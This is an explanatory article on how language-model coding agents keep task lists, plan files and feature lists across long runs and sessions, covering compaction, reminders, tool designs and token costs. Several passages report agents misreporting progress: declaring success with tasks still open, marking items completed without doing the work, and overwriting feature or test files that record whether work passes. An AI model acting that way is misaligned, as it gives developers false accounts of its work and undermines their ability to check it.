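# Task lists, checklists and goal stacks in language-model agents

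## What a task list does in a language-model agent

A task list in a language-model agent is a set of subtasks that the agent records in a tool or a file, outside its running text. Each item has a status, usually pending, in progress or completed. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools (such as a file reader, a command line or a web search), reading the results and acting again until it stops. Coding agents, which edit and test software for a developer, made task lists familiar in 2025, but not all of them still rely on one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supplies its list tools to some models only when the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

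A developer might ask a coding agent to add rate limiting to a web service, which means capping the number of requests one client can send in a given period. This small job has four parts: find the request handler (the code that receives each incoming request), write the limiter, test it and document it. An agent can do the job with or without a task list. What the list adds depends on how the agent's loop works and what information the loop loses over a long run.

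### The agent loop

A language model by itself keeps nothing between calls. The software around it, called the scaffold or, in many sources, the "harness", carries information from one call to the next. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the layer of tools, memory, permission limits and execution loops that turns a stateless model into an agent capable of long tasks.

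*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles the model's input from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the local machine and the developer's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the scaffold to run something. In the rate-limiting job, the first tool call would probably be a search for the code that handles requests. The scaffold runs the search, appends the call and its output to the earlier input, and sends the whole text back to the model. The model might then call a tool to open one of the matching files. The loop continues until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control returns to the developer.

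A short job takes few rounds. In Anthropic's example of repairing failing tests in one file, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports that all three pass. A larger job, such as restructuring a module and updating its tests, can take dozens of tool calls.

This basic loop doesn't check whether the job is finished. The run ends when the model stops calling tools, so the model can end it by reporting success even if the limiter has no tests or documentation.

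The input also grows with every round. In Codex, each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation and save time. When something changes mid-run, such as the working folder, the scaffold therefore adds a message at the end instead of editing the earlier text. It also appends each call that updates a task list, so the newest version of the list is near the end of the input and the older versions remain above it.

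### The context window and compaction

The context window limits this growth. It is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can handle in one call, and Bolin points out that it covers output as well as input. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, one with a window of 400,000 tokens and the others with windows of about a million.

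Tool results take up 70 to 80 percent of the context window in many sessions, according to Bui (2026) in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a report on the open-source agent OpenDev. In an early version of OpenDev, running a long test suite could add 30,000 tokens in a single step.

When the window is nearly full, the scaffold shortens the earlier text, a process called compaction. Usually, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Salle and colleagues say most scaffolds do this when the window is 90 to 95 percent full. OpenDev compacts more gradually. It replaces older tool results with short pointers to saved files at 80 percent, deletes some results at 85 percent, and summarises the conversation only at 99 percent.

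*Slipstream* (2026) describes the context as the agent's working state: observations, constraints, partial progress and unresolved subgoals. If the summary of that context omits any of these and no file records it, the agent loses it for the rest of the run.

### How an early instruction loses influence

An agent can stop following a rule that is still in its context window. Suppose the developer's request also said to run the full test suite after every edit. In Bui's description of this case, the agent runs the tests for the first few turns but stops after about 20 tool calls, as file contents and command outputs pile up. OpenDev's developers consistently saw such lapses in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. Bui attributes them to the instruction's position at the start of the input, because recent text has more influence on the next output. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot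 Control* (2026) raises the same concern about a robot arm, where the instruction to avoid an obstacle can be tens of thousands of tokens back by the time the arm gets near it.

Bui's account is an engineer's observation without counts, but McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured compliance across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The agent was instructed to begin every new or changed function with a fixed comment, a rule so simple that failures to follow it are unlikely to come from misunderstanding. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 percent with each further function in a session. Much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, and it was detectable on only two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan found the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test for it, so the evidence is only suggestive.

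Compaction can remove the rule entirely. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules, which prohibited copying the original, prohibited internet access, and required an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule missing from one cannot be recovered in later ones. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

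In the same study's 44 real sessions between developers and coding agents, summaries lost 6.2 percent of the requirements about what to build and 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work. In the rate limiter example, a summary is therefore much more likely to lose "run the tests after every edit" than "document it". This also somewhat weakens the case for task lists, since a list of four subtasks naturally includes what to build, but includes instructions about how to work only if the agent adds them.

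Compacting the context earlier and more often barely lowered scores on long benchmarks for the two models with million-token windows where the comparison was informative. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the fixed goal and to the files on disk, which let an agent recover its progress by rereading its own work.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) offers a rival account of why long runs go wrong. It compared agents on decision tasks of increasing length and found that the number of dependent steps mattered more than the amount of text. Each doubling of the task's length cut the odds of success by about a third when agents had the full history in view, and by about half when their context window was restricted. One would expect the opposite if too much text were the cause. If the finding also holds for coding, a list that only repeats old text near the end of the input addresses at most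 part of the problem.

### A list compared with other kinds of plan

An agent can have a plan without having a task list. The model may work out the four steps of the rate-limiting job in its reasoning, the text that many models produce before they act, but a plan kept there is hard for anything outside the model to use. Codex passes earlier reasoning back to the model in encrypted form with a short summary, so a program on the developer's machine cannot read the full text. Reasoning can also be lost during compaction. One of the compaction methods that Salle and colleagues tried removes it before summarising, which lowered GPT-5.4's score on a research-replication benchmark from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower Claude Opus 4.6's score.

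A plan can also be part of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of every input. A scaffold for fixing bugs might tell the model to locate the fault, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch. This text doesn't change from job to job or as a job advances, so it gives the order of work but has no place to record which steps are done.

A task list is specific to the job and changes with it. Halfway through, the list for the rate limiter might read:

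1. Find the request handler: completed
2. Write the limiter: in progress
3. Test it: pending
4. Document it: pending

The model writes the list by calling a tool or editing a file, and the scaffold or the disk stores it. Because the statuses have a fixed format, a program can count the open items, display them to the developer or put them back in front of the model after a compaction. The program cannot determine from the list whether the limiter works. Classical agent programs could test the entries in a similar store, the goal base, whereas "completed" in a task list is a label that the model wrote.

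Task lists are meant for larger jobs. In the coding agent Crush, the tool description *todos.md* recommends a list for work with three or more distinct steps and advises against one for a single straightforward task.

### From task queues to built-in lists

Task lists came to language-model agents in the spring of 2023 with BabyAGI, a Python script of roughly 140 lines by the venture investor Yohei Nakajima. Fast Company Middle East reported that Nakajima copied his own routine of starting with the first task on his list, adding tasks during the day and reprioritising at night. According to Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?*, the script had a model carry out a task, used the outcome to create new tasks, reordered the queue and repeated the process until the queue was empty or a stop condition applied. Fortune (2023) noted that the original version did not act on its answers and that its code was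 simpler than that of Auto-GPT, another agent from the same period. The script is now archived. According to VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, it did not solve real problems well but taught thousands of developers the pattern.

BabyAGI's script managed the task queue and called the model to work through it. In the coding agents of 2025, the model's own tool calls drove the loop, and the list was a tool the model could choose whether to use. Claude Code had a tool named TodoWrite. OpenAI's command-line version of Codex, launched in April 2025, had a built-in tool named update_plan by January 2026. Smaller projects used the same design. In *CP-Agent*, Szeider (2025) gave a Python agent for constraint problems an optional to-do tool and ran the agent with and without it.

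### Three claims and how to test them

The first claim for task lists is that an agent that keeps its open items in view will finish more of its tasks correctly. The second is that it will persist until the task is done or has turned out to be impossible. Agents do stop early. Bui describes agents that declare success with half the list open despite an instruction to finish everything, and in one of their benchmarks Salle and colleagues had the scaffold send a message to carry on whenever the model produced text without a tool call. The third claim is inspectability, meaning that a person or a program can tell from the list what the agent is doing and has done. Fu and colleagues make a similar argument for code and other machine-readable records, which let a scaffold diagnose failures and preserve progress between steps.

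Two benchmarks recur in tests of the first claim. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-validated tasks taken from real issues on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The agent receives an issue and edits the project. The evaluator then checks that the change resolves the issue and that the required existing tests still pass (*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, 2026).

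Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of realistic command-line tasks that involve compiling programs, setting up environments and debugging over several rounds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) uses an extended version, Terminal-Bench Pro, which has 400 tasks in eight domains and about 28 tests per task.

Both benchmarks score the end result, so researchers have to look for evidence on persistence and inspectability in the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps. They can use it to see when the agent stopped and whether the task list matched the work.

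Researchers can use an ablation to estimate how much a task list contributes to an agent's performance. They run the agent on a set of tasks, then remove the list, hold everything else fixed and run the same tasks again. A high score with the list is weak evidence that the list helped, since the model or another part of the scaffold may be responsible. If the agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with the list tool and 57 without it, the tool's estimated contribution is three tasks. A gap that small could be due to chance, because the same agent can succeed on a task one day and fail on it the next. For this reason, Szeider averaged results over three runs. Records of agents in everyday use can't replace an ablation. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) makes this point about collections of code changes that agents have submitted to public projects, where both the model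 and its tools vary from case to case.

An ablation's result also applies only to the combination of harness, model and benchmark tested. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which examined planning, context management and the choice of tools across four models and two benchmarks, calls its estimates conditional effects for that reason. A list tool that helps one model may have no effect on another, or may slow it down.

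## The list tool, its statuses and its reminders

Ablating a task list usually removes several things at once. When *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* switched planning off, the agent lost the list tool, the instructions for using it, a reminder to start a plan, and the copy of the plan that the scaffold added to the input before every turn. (A turn here is one call to the model, along with any tools the scaffold then runs.) All of these parts vary between agents, which affects how easily an item goes missing and how many tokens the list uses.

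### From creation to deletion

Claude Code's current tools handle each step in an item's life with a separate call. A model with access to them (by default, only older models have it) uses TaskCreate to add an item, TaskUpdate to change one, TaskList to read back the list and TaskGet to read one item in full. For the rate-limiting job, the model would begin with four TaskCreate calls. Cut down to the fields that matter here, the call for the second item is:

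```
TaskCreate
  subject:     "Write the limiter"
  activeForm:  "Writing the limiter"
```

The subject is the text of the item. The activeForm is a label for the same work in progress, which a display can show while the item is active. The model sets neither a status nor an identifier. A new item starts as pending, and Claude Code assigns an ID and returns it in the result of the call. If that ID is 2, the model starts and finishes the item with two further calls:

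```
TaskUpdate   taskId: "2"   status: "in_progress"
TaskUpdate   taskId: "2"   status: "completed"
```

According to Anthropic's documentation of these tools, the model marks an item completed when the work finishes successfully, and gives an item it no longer needs the status "deleted". If the developer mentions halfway through that a colleague will write the documentation, the model can delete "Document it" instead of marking it completed, so the list doesn't record work the agent never did.

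The model also decides whether a job needs a list. Anthropic's documentation gives four occasions for one: a job with at least three distinct actions, a request that contains several tasks, a long operation, and an explicit request for a list. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 3)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a tool modelled on Claude Code's for Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications. That tool's description has the same threshold of three steps.

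Scaffolds differ more on when the model should write the list. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the instructions required the model to create a plan as its first action on any job of about three steps or more. In the walk-through in *Claude Code Demystified*, the model read three source files before it planned any changes. A plan written before any reading is partly guesswork. For example, if the project already contains a half-finished limiter, "Write the limiter" is the wrong item. In OpenDev, as Bui describes it, a planning agent that can't edit the project's code can first explore it and write a plan to a file. The developer approves the plan or asks for changes, and the main agent then works through the steps with its list tools.

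When OpenAI added a planning tool to Codex in 2025, its instructions prohibited steps that the agent couldn't carry out, such as merging its own pull requests (proposals to add its changes to a project). An item like that would either stay open for the whole run or be marked complete when it wasn't.

### Resending the whole list or editing one item

Codex's tool, update_plan, has no separate calls for creating and changing items. The model sends an optional explanation and the complete plan, in which every entry has a step and a status. Once the agent has found the request handler, the call might be:

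```
update_plan
  explanation: "The handler is in server.py"
  plan:
    "Find the request handler"   completed
    "Write the limiter"          in_progress
    "Test it"                    pending
    "Document it"                pending
```

The scaffold replaces the old plan with the new one. TodoWrite, Claude Code's older list tool, works the same way, and a setting still lets users choose it over the four newer tools.

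The advantages of this design are that the model doesn't need to remember identifiers, can complete one item and activate the next in a single call, and restates the whole plan every time. The rate-limiting job takes five update_plan calls: one to create the list with its first item active, three to move from one item to the next, and one to complete the last. With Claude Code's newer tools, the same job takes 12 calls, four to create the items and eight to change their statuses. The model can send several of these in one turn, but if it sends them one at a time, each call requires another pass over the entire input.

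When the model resends the list, it can lose an item by leaving it out. Suppose it finishes the tests and sends a plan with three completed entries, omitting "Document it". The program replaces the four-item list with this one, so a progress display shows three of three and a check for open items finds none.

The program can't simply reject the shorter list, because the model also deletes items on purpose by leaving them out. Codex's plan has only the three usual statuses, none of which means deleted. Its items also have no IDs, so if the model rewords "Test it" as "Test the limiter under load", a program that compares the two lists finds one item missing and one new. The items in Tzolov's tool have IDs, which would make such a comparison easier.

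A dropped item can also disappear from the developer's screen. The Agent Client Protocol is a standard format in which coding agents report their progress to a client, the program that displays it to the user. Under the protocol's *Agent Plan*, an agent must send every entry with each update, and the client must replace its current plan with the new one. Version 2 of *Agent Plan* adds a "cancelled" status. If an agent gave every abandoned item this status, those items would stay visible, and a scaffold could treat a missing entry as an error.

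Resending the whole list also uses many more tokens as the list grows. If each item takes 50 tokens to write, a list of 20 items takes 1,000 tokens, and completing the items one by one takes 21 calls, or 21,000 tokens of model output. With a tool that edits single items, the model would write about 1,000 tokens to create the list and another 800 to make 40 status changes, two for each item, at 20 tokens per change. For a list of four items, the difference hardly matters.

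Editing one item at a time avoids accidental omission, since an item stays on the list until a call changes it. If the model doesn't update "Document it", the item remains pending, and the scaffold or the developer can still find it. However, every update depends on the right ID, which the model receives only in the result of TaskCreate. If compaction removes that result, the model has to call TaskList or guess. A program can reject an ID that doesn't exist, but it will accept a valid ID for the wrong item. If the model sends ID 4 after finishing the tests, "Document it" becomes completed and "Test it" stays open.

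Models also get field names wrong. Claude Code accepts "id" or "task_id" in place of "taskId", and "active_form" in place of "activeForm", and corrects them before it runs the call. The correction doesn't appear in the record of calls that other software can read, so Anthropic advises developers not to assume that the correct name is always there. TaskCreate's input also doesn't contain the new task's ID, so a log of calls without their results can show that item 2 is complete without showing what item 2 was. Anthropic's sample progress display solves this by matching each call with its result.

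Docker's *Todo Tool* falls between the two designs. An agent can create one or more items in a single call, update the status of one or more, and ask for the current list. This keeps the number of calls low without requiring the model to repeat unchanged items.

None of these tool makers reports how often models drop items or use the wrong ID. Based only on how the tools work, editing single items is safer for long lists, because the most likely mistake is a forgotten update, which leaves the item open and visible. For short lists, the simplicity of a single call may well matter more.

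### The rule that only one item may be in progress

Many list tools have a rule that only one item may be in progress at a time. The rule lets a developer see at a glance what the agent is working on. Tzolov also argues that it makes the agent work through the items in sequence. It can do so only indirectly, because it restricts an item's status label and not the agent's actions. While "Write the limiter" is marked in progress, the list tool doesn't stop the agent from editing the documentation.

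Often the limit on steps in progress is only an instruction to the model. Codex's tool description allows at most one step in progress, whereas OpenAI's accompanying instructions have called for exactly one until everything is done. Under the looser wording, the agent can have no active step while it waits for the developer's answer. The instructions for GPT-5.1 added that the model must mark a step in progress before marking it completed, and should not mark several steps completed in a batch afterwards. Yet the same instructions let the model mark every step completed if a single pass of work had covered them all. A model could reasonably follow either passage, so a developer watching the list might see steady progress or a single jump at the end.

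Other tools enforce the limit of one active item in code. Suppose the model is halfway through writing the limiter, decides to write a test first, and activates "Test it" without changing the status of "Write the limiter". If the limit is only an instruction, the list now has two active items. Tzolov's tool doesn't allow this, and some agents that copied update_plan return an error for a plan with two active steps. The model then has to send a corrected plan, which takes another call but leaves it with an accurate view of the list.

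OpenDev repairs the list instead. When the model activates a second item, the program returns the previous active item to "todo". The list then satisfies the rule, and the run continues. But "Write the limiter" now has the same status as an unstarted item, although half the code exists. After a compaction, the model may be able to learn that the work is under way only from the project's files. A "paused" status would preserve that information, but the model would have one more label to keep up to date.

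The rule of one active item fits badly with parallel work. In OpenDev, the main agent can start several subagents, or helper agents, that work on parts of a job at the same time. If one looks for the request handler while another studies the existing tests, two items are in progress, but the list can show only one as active. Anthropic's sample progress display can handle this case because it counts the items in progress and shows a label for each.

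In early versions of OpenDev, subagents had the same tools as the main agent, and Bui reports conflicts when both tried to update the list at the same time. OpenDev now limits the problem by withholding the list tools from subagents, so only the main agent can edit the list.

Code can enforce rules about the form of a list, such as its permitted statuses or the number of active items. If it had a copy of the previous list, it could also reject a change directly from pending to completed. But a model can satisfy all of these rules without doing any work, by marking an item active and then marking it completed a moment later.

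### How the list returns to the model

A list held in the scaffold's memory affects the model's next step only if the scaffold puts it back into the model's input.

The simplest way to show the model its list is to leave it in the history, as Codex does with each update_plan call. This needs no extra machinery, but the list moves further from the end of the input with every file the agent reads. If the model writes the list on turn 1 and next updates it on turn 21, the file contents and test output from the turns in between separate the two versions. The model also has to ignore the older copies, in which finished items are still marked as pending.

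A list kept only in the message history is lost when the messages containing it are dropped. Tzolov warns that his tool depends on the application's chat memory, which stores earlier messages and passes them back to the model. His example configuration keeps a window of recent messages, so if the agent goes long enough without updating the list, the last copy falls outside the window and the model no longer receives it.

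The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* keeps the current plan in the program's memory, outside the conversation. Before each model call, it appends the plan to the end of the input, with a short instruction to keep one item in progress and mark items completed as soon as they are done. It doesn't save this text in the conversation history, so the next turn's input contains only the newest plan. In the rate limiter example, the model would see the four items and their current statuses right before choosing each action, even after 60 turns.

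Compaction can't remove a plan that the program stores separately. In this study, though, an agent without a plan could still get an informal list of open work from the summary, whose template had headings for the goal, completed work, pending work and the next step.

Scaffolds can also insert a reminder only when the list is missing or the model seems to be ignoring it. In the same study, if the agent had no plan on its first turn, the scaffold added a request to create one before doing anything else.

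Thariq (2026), a member of the Claude Code team, recounts in *Lessons from Building Claude Code* that the model often forgot what it had to do even with TodoWrite, so the team had the scaffold insert a reminder every five turns. Newer models no longer needed the reminders, which made them treat the list as fixed instead of revising it. Thariq gives no figures, but this drawback is plausible. If the agent discovers that the web service already has a limiter, a repeated message that presents "Write the limiter" as the current task encourages it to write another one.

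OpenDev ties its reminders to events. After each round of tool calls, the scaffold checks for eight conditions. Two of them concern the list: the agent is about to finish while items are still open, or it keeps working after completing them all. In the first case, the scaffold adds a message naming the open items. If the agent tried to end the rate-limiting job without writing the documentation, its next input would end with a note that "Document it" was unfinished.

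Bui found that these messages need a limit, because in earlier versions some reminders appeared on every round and the agent began to loop on them. OpenDev now sends the message about open items at most twice, and the one about a completed list only once. If the agent still tries to stop after two reminders, the scaffold lets it.

The scaffold also sends the reminders as user messages, even though no user wrote them. Bui reports, without giving numbers, that models followed them noticeably more often in this form than as system messages, which carry the scaffold's standing instructions. But someone who reads the trajectory later can mistake a message from the scaffold for one from the developer.

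Scaffolds can combine these methods. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* used a reminder until the model had a plan, then switched to fresh insertion. OpenDev does not intervene while the agent makes normal progress. This avoids repetition, but the list may be far back in the history for most of the run.

### Manus and the rewritten to-do file

The best-known argument for repeating the list comes from Ji (2025), who describes the general-purpose agent Manus in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. On complex tasks, Manus tends to create a file named todo.md and check off items as it goes. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls, and over such a long loop the model can drift off topic or forget earlier goals. Each time Manus rewrites the file, the list appears again at the end of the input, a practice Ji calls recitation.

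Copying a goal to the end of the input helps the model follow it, without any change to the model, partly because recent text has a stronger influence. Models also use information from the middle of a long input less reliably, a weakness researchers call "lost in the middle". A goal from the developer's first message ends up in the middle as the history grows.

In the rate-limiting job, Manus might write all four items to todo.md, find the handler, and then rewrite the file with the first item checked. The benefit would come from rewriting the other three lines, which would put the remaining goals back into recent text. An agent that changed only the status of item 1 would miss most of this effect, because its call would contain an ID and a status but no goals. Recitation therefore works better with tools that resend the whole list, or with a scaffold that inserts the list automatically.

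Ji supports the practice with experience from four rebuilds of the agent's framework and from use by millions of people. The post doesn't compare Manus with and without todo.md or report how often either version lost track of a goal. Ji presents the lessons as patterns that worked for Manus, not as universal truths. Tzolov goes further and promises agents that never skip steps, also without a test. In the 2026 harness study, which compared agents with and without planning, planning changed the stronger models' accuracy very little.

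Models imitate patterns in their input, and Ji warns in the same post that a history full of similar actions can lead an agent to continue the pattern when it no longer makes sense. Manus had this problem when it reviewed a batch of 20 résumés. Ji doesn't apply the warning to todo.md, but dozens of nearly identical rewrites of that file are also a repetitive pattern.

### What the repeated list costs

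The way in which the list returns to the model has a large effect on the number of tokens it uses. As an illustration, and not a measurement of any agent, take a list of 200 tokens and a run of 80 turns. If the scaffold adds the list afresh each turn without storing it, the model reads one copy per turn:

80 × 200 = 16,000 input tokens

If the scaffold stores a new copy every turn, the copies accumulate. The model reads one copy on turn 1, two on turn 2 and 80 on turn 80:

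200 × (1 + 2 + … + 80) = 200 × 3,240 = 648,000 input tokens

The second total is about 40 times the first, although the model sees the same current list in both cases.

Few agents would store a copy of the list every turn. Codex adds one only when the model updates the plan. Suppose the five update_plan calls for the rate limiter come on turns 1, 21, 41, 61 and 80. The model rereads the first copy on 79 later turns, the second on 59, the third on 39 and the fourth on 19. At 200 tokens per copy, those 196 readings total 39,200 tokens. A scaffold that stored a reminder with the full list every five turns would produce 616 readings, or 123,200 tokens.

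Prompt caching can lower the cost of these tokens, because the provider charges less for the opening part of an input that it can reuse from the previous call. Ji gives the 2025 prices for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as $3 per million uncached input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. The table applies those prices to the example. With caching, each copy is charged at full price the first time the model reads it and at a tenth of that price afterwards. The figures exclude any fee for writing to the cache.

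| How the list reaches the model | Input tokens over 80 turns | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh copy each turn, not stored | 16,000 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Left in the history after five updates | 39,200 | $0.12 | $0.01 |
| Stored with a reminder every five turns | 123,200 | $0.37 | $0.05 |
| New copy stored every turn | 648,000 | $1.94 | $0.24 |

With caching, storing a copy every turn is still the most expensive method, but it costs about five times as much as fresh insertion instead of about 40 times. Caching also reverses the order of the two cheapest methods, because a fresh copy is new text each time and always costs full price, while a copy that stays in the history soon becomes cheap to reread.

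These costs are small compared with the cost of the rest of the run. If the input grows evenly to 100,000 tokens over the 80 turns, the model reads about 4 million tokens in total, which cost roughly $12 without caching and $1.50 with it. At cached prices, each turn's list adds about 3 percent to the bill if it is generated fresh and about 16 percent if a copy is stored every turn.

Caching lowers the price of old copies, but they still take up space in the context window. By turn 80, the scaffold that stores a copy every turn has used 16,000 tokens on 80 copies of the list, 79 of which are out of date. It will therefore need compaction sooner than a scaffold that keeps a single copy.

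Caching is also a good reason to put the list at the end of the input. Ji points out that a difference of a single token makes the cache useless from that token onward. If a scaffold kept the list near the top and edited it in place, every status change would force the provider to process all the later text again. With 50,000 tokens of history below the list, one change from pending to in progress would add about 14 cents, more than fresh insertion adds over a whole run. Fresh insertion at the end still requires a little extra processing. The next input no longer contains the old copy of the list, so the cached part stops where that copy began, and the provider has to process the model's latest tool call as new text. Such calls are short, and in Manus the input is on average about 100 times as long as the output.

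The list tool uses tokens even when the model never calls it, because its description and instructions are part of the input. *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026) reports that planning guidance appeared in six places in Codex, including the main instructions, the compaction prompt and the prompt for continuing a long-term goal. The article adds that when Codex runs in an automated pipeline, nobody looks at the plan panel, but the calls and longer prompts still use tokens.

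Since September 2026, Codex has left out both the tool and this guidance unless the user turns them on, according to *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (2026). Instructions written by users stay in place, so if a project's instructions require the agent to update the plan after every step, the model still receives that rule but has no tool for following it, and Codex doesn't show an error.

Ji advises against adding or removing tools during a run, even though supplying the list tool only once a job turns out to be long might save these tokens. Most models receive the tool descriptions near the start of the input, so adding a tool on turn 30 would invalidate the cache for nearly everything after them. Removing a tool can also confuse the model, because the history still contains calls to it. In practice, someone has to decide whether to give the agent a list tool before anyone knows how long the job will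 be.

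## Lists kept in files and shared between sessions and agents

A list that the scaffold keeps in memory can survive compaction, but it disappears when the program exits. If the developer closes the terminal while the agent is halfway through writing the limiter, the next session starts without the list or the earlier conversation, although the half-written code is still on disk. CircleCI's *Claude Code's Task Tool* reports that most developers ignored Claude Code's original to-do feature because its lists disappeared this way.

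An agent can keep its list between sessions by saving it in a file. Docker's Todo tool keeps items only for the current session, and Docker's *Tasks Tool* describes a second tool that stores them in a file in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can parse. Later sessions can read and update this file. But a saved list gives a new session only part of what it needs. From the entry "Write the limiter: in progress", an agent can't tell how to start the web service, which approach failed yesterday, or which half of the limiter is written. Agents that work across many sessions therefore usually keep notes and a history of the code as well.

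### Anthropic's feature list and progress notes

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares long-running agent work to a software project in which engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of the previous shift. In a test, even Claude Opus 4.5 fell short when given only a short prompt to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see that several features existed, and declare the job done.

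Anthropic's solution gives the first session, called the initializer, a different prompt from the others. The initializer prepares the project for later sessions. It writes a list of features, a file for progress notes, and a script that starts the development server. It also makes the first commit in Git, a version control system that stores successive snapshots of the code, each with a message.

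For the copy of claude.ai, the initializer expanded the short prompt into more than 200 features. Each entry has a description, the steps for checking it, and a field that records whether the feature passes. All of them start as false. An entry for the rate limiter in the same format might be:

```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "The service refuses requests over the limit",
  "steps": [
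    "Send 100 requests within one minute",
    "Send one more request",
    "Verify that the service returns an error"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every later session then follows the same routine, which Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, also describe:

1. Check the working directory, then read the progress notes and the recent Git history.
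2. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that doesn't pass yet.
3. Start the server and check that the basic functions still work. For the chat website, this meant opening a new chat, sending a message and receiving a reply.
4. Build the chosen feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. If the test succeeds, change the feature's mark to true, commit the code and add a summary to the progress notes.

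The agent does the check in step 3 before any new work because building on a broken application is likely to make it worse. If a change breaks the application, the agent can use Git to return to a working version.

The feature list addresses both of the original failures. An agent that takes one feature at a time is less likely to run out of context partway through, and an agent that sees a working chat window can also see 120 entries still marked false. But at roughly 100 tokens per entry, reading 200 entries uses about 20,000 tokens at the start of every session, a tenth of a 200,000-token context window. A script that printed only the unfinished entries would use fewer tokens as the project advanced.

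Anthropic chose JSON for the list after some experimentation, because the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file (ordinary text with simple formatting marks). The post gives no counts of such changes. The prompt also instructs the agent to edit only the marks showing whether each item passes, and calls removing or editing tests unacceptable. Progress notes are free text. Anthropic's prompting guide for the Claude 4 models recommends structured formats for test results and task status, but free text for general progress.

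As Prabaker and Wilson point out, the choice of JSON doesn't prevent destructive edits. A scaffold could prevent them more easily here than with an ordinary task list, because the agent has no legitimate reason to delete a feature. The scaffold could compare the new file with the old one and reject any change outside the pass marks.

A list this rigid also preserves the initializer's mistakes. Wilson said that the initializer could list hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out poor design decisions. In a follow-up from March 2026, Anthropic replaced the initializer with a planning agent that describes the product and leaves most technical details open, so that early errors are less likely to spread.

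The follow-up also dropped the fresh sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, and compaction alone didn't fix this. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the agents could run in one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped having the agents work on one feature at a time, but they still kept their shared state in files. Stronger models therefore seem to have less need for small, prescribed steps, but they still need a record outside the context window.

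Anthropic's evidence comes from building web applications, and the 2025 post doesn't separate the effect of the feature list from the effects of the notes, prompts and browser tests. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of the method in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. Mario Zechner, who wrote the coding agent Pi, prefers plain files to a built-in list.

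### OpenAI's PLANS.md

For long jobs, OpenAI puts the task list inside a longer document. *ExecPlans and PLANS.md* (Vaughan, 2026) traces this approach to a talk by Aaron Friel of OpenAI at the company's 2025 developer conference. PLANS.md contains the rules and a skeleton for an execution plan, or ExecPlan. The project's AGENTS.md file contains standing instructions for coding agents, including one for Codex to write an ExecPlan before a complex feature or a large restructuring of the code.

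Vaughan (2026), in *The ExecPlan Pattern*, counts 12 required sections:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose / Big Picture | What users will be able to do after the change |
| Progress | Checkboxes for the steps, with times |
| Surprises & Discoveries | Unexpected behaviour, with evidence |
| Decision Log | Each decision and the reason for it |
| Outcomes & Retrospective | Results, remaining gaps and lessons |
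| Context and Orientation | The relevant files and how they fit together |
| Plan of Work | The planned edits, in prose |
| Concrete Steps | Commands to run and the output to expect |
| Validation and Acceptance | How to check that the change works |
| Idempotence and Recovery | How to repeat or undo a step safely |
| Artifacts and Notes | Important output and code excerpts |
| Interfaces and Dependencies | The functions and libraries the result must use |

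The agent writes the plan and must keep its Progress, Surprises & Discoveries, Decision Log, and Outcomes & Retrospective sections up to date as it works. It updates Progress whenever it stops, and if a step is only partly done, it splits the entry into the finished part and the remainder. In the rate-limiting job, "Write the limiter" might become a checked item for counting requests and an unchecked item for refusing them. This is more useful after an interrupted session than a status of "in progress", which doesn't record how far the work has got. When the agent changes its approach, it must also revise the other sections so that the commands and tests still match the plan.

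An agent without any memory, or a human novice, should be able to read a good plan from top to bottom and produce a working result, according to *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, a forum user's reconstruction of the skeleton. The plan must therefore explain the project as well as list the remaining work.

All this makes an ExecPlan more work to maintain than a feature list. Changing a feature's mark from false to true is a small edit that a program can check, but no simple program can check whether the Decision Log is complete or whether the Context and Orientation section still describes the code.

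Vaughan reports seven-hour sessions from a single prompt with an ExecPlan, and a 25-hour session that produced about 30,000 lines of code with a four-file variant. He argues that the success of a complex session depends more on the planning scaffold than on the model. Long sessions are weak evidence for this, because an agent can run for hours without producing correct code, and a strong model might have run as long without the plan.

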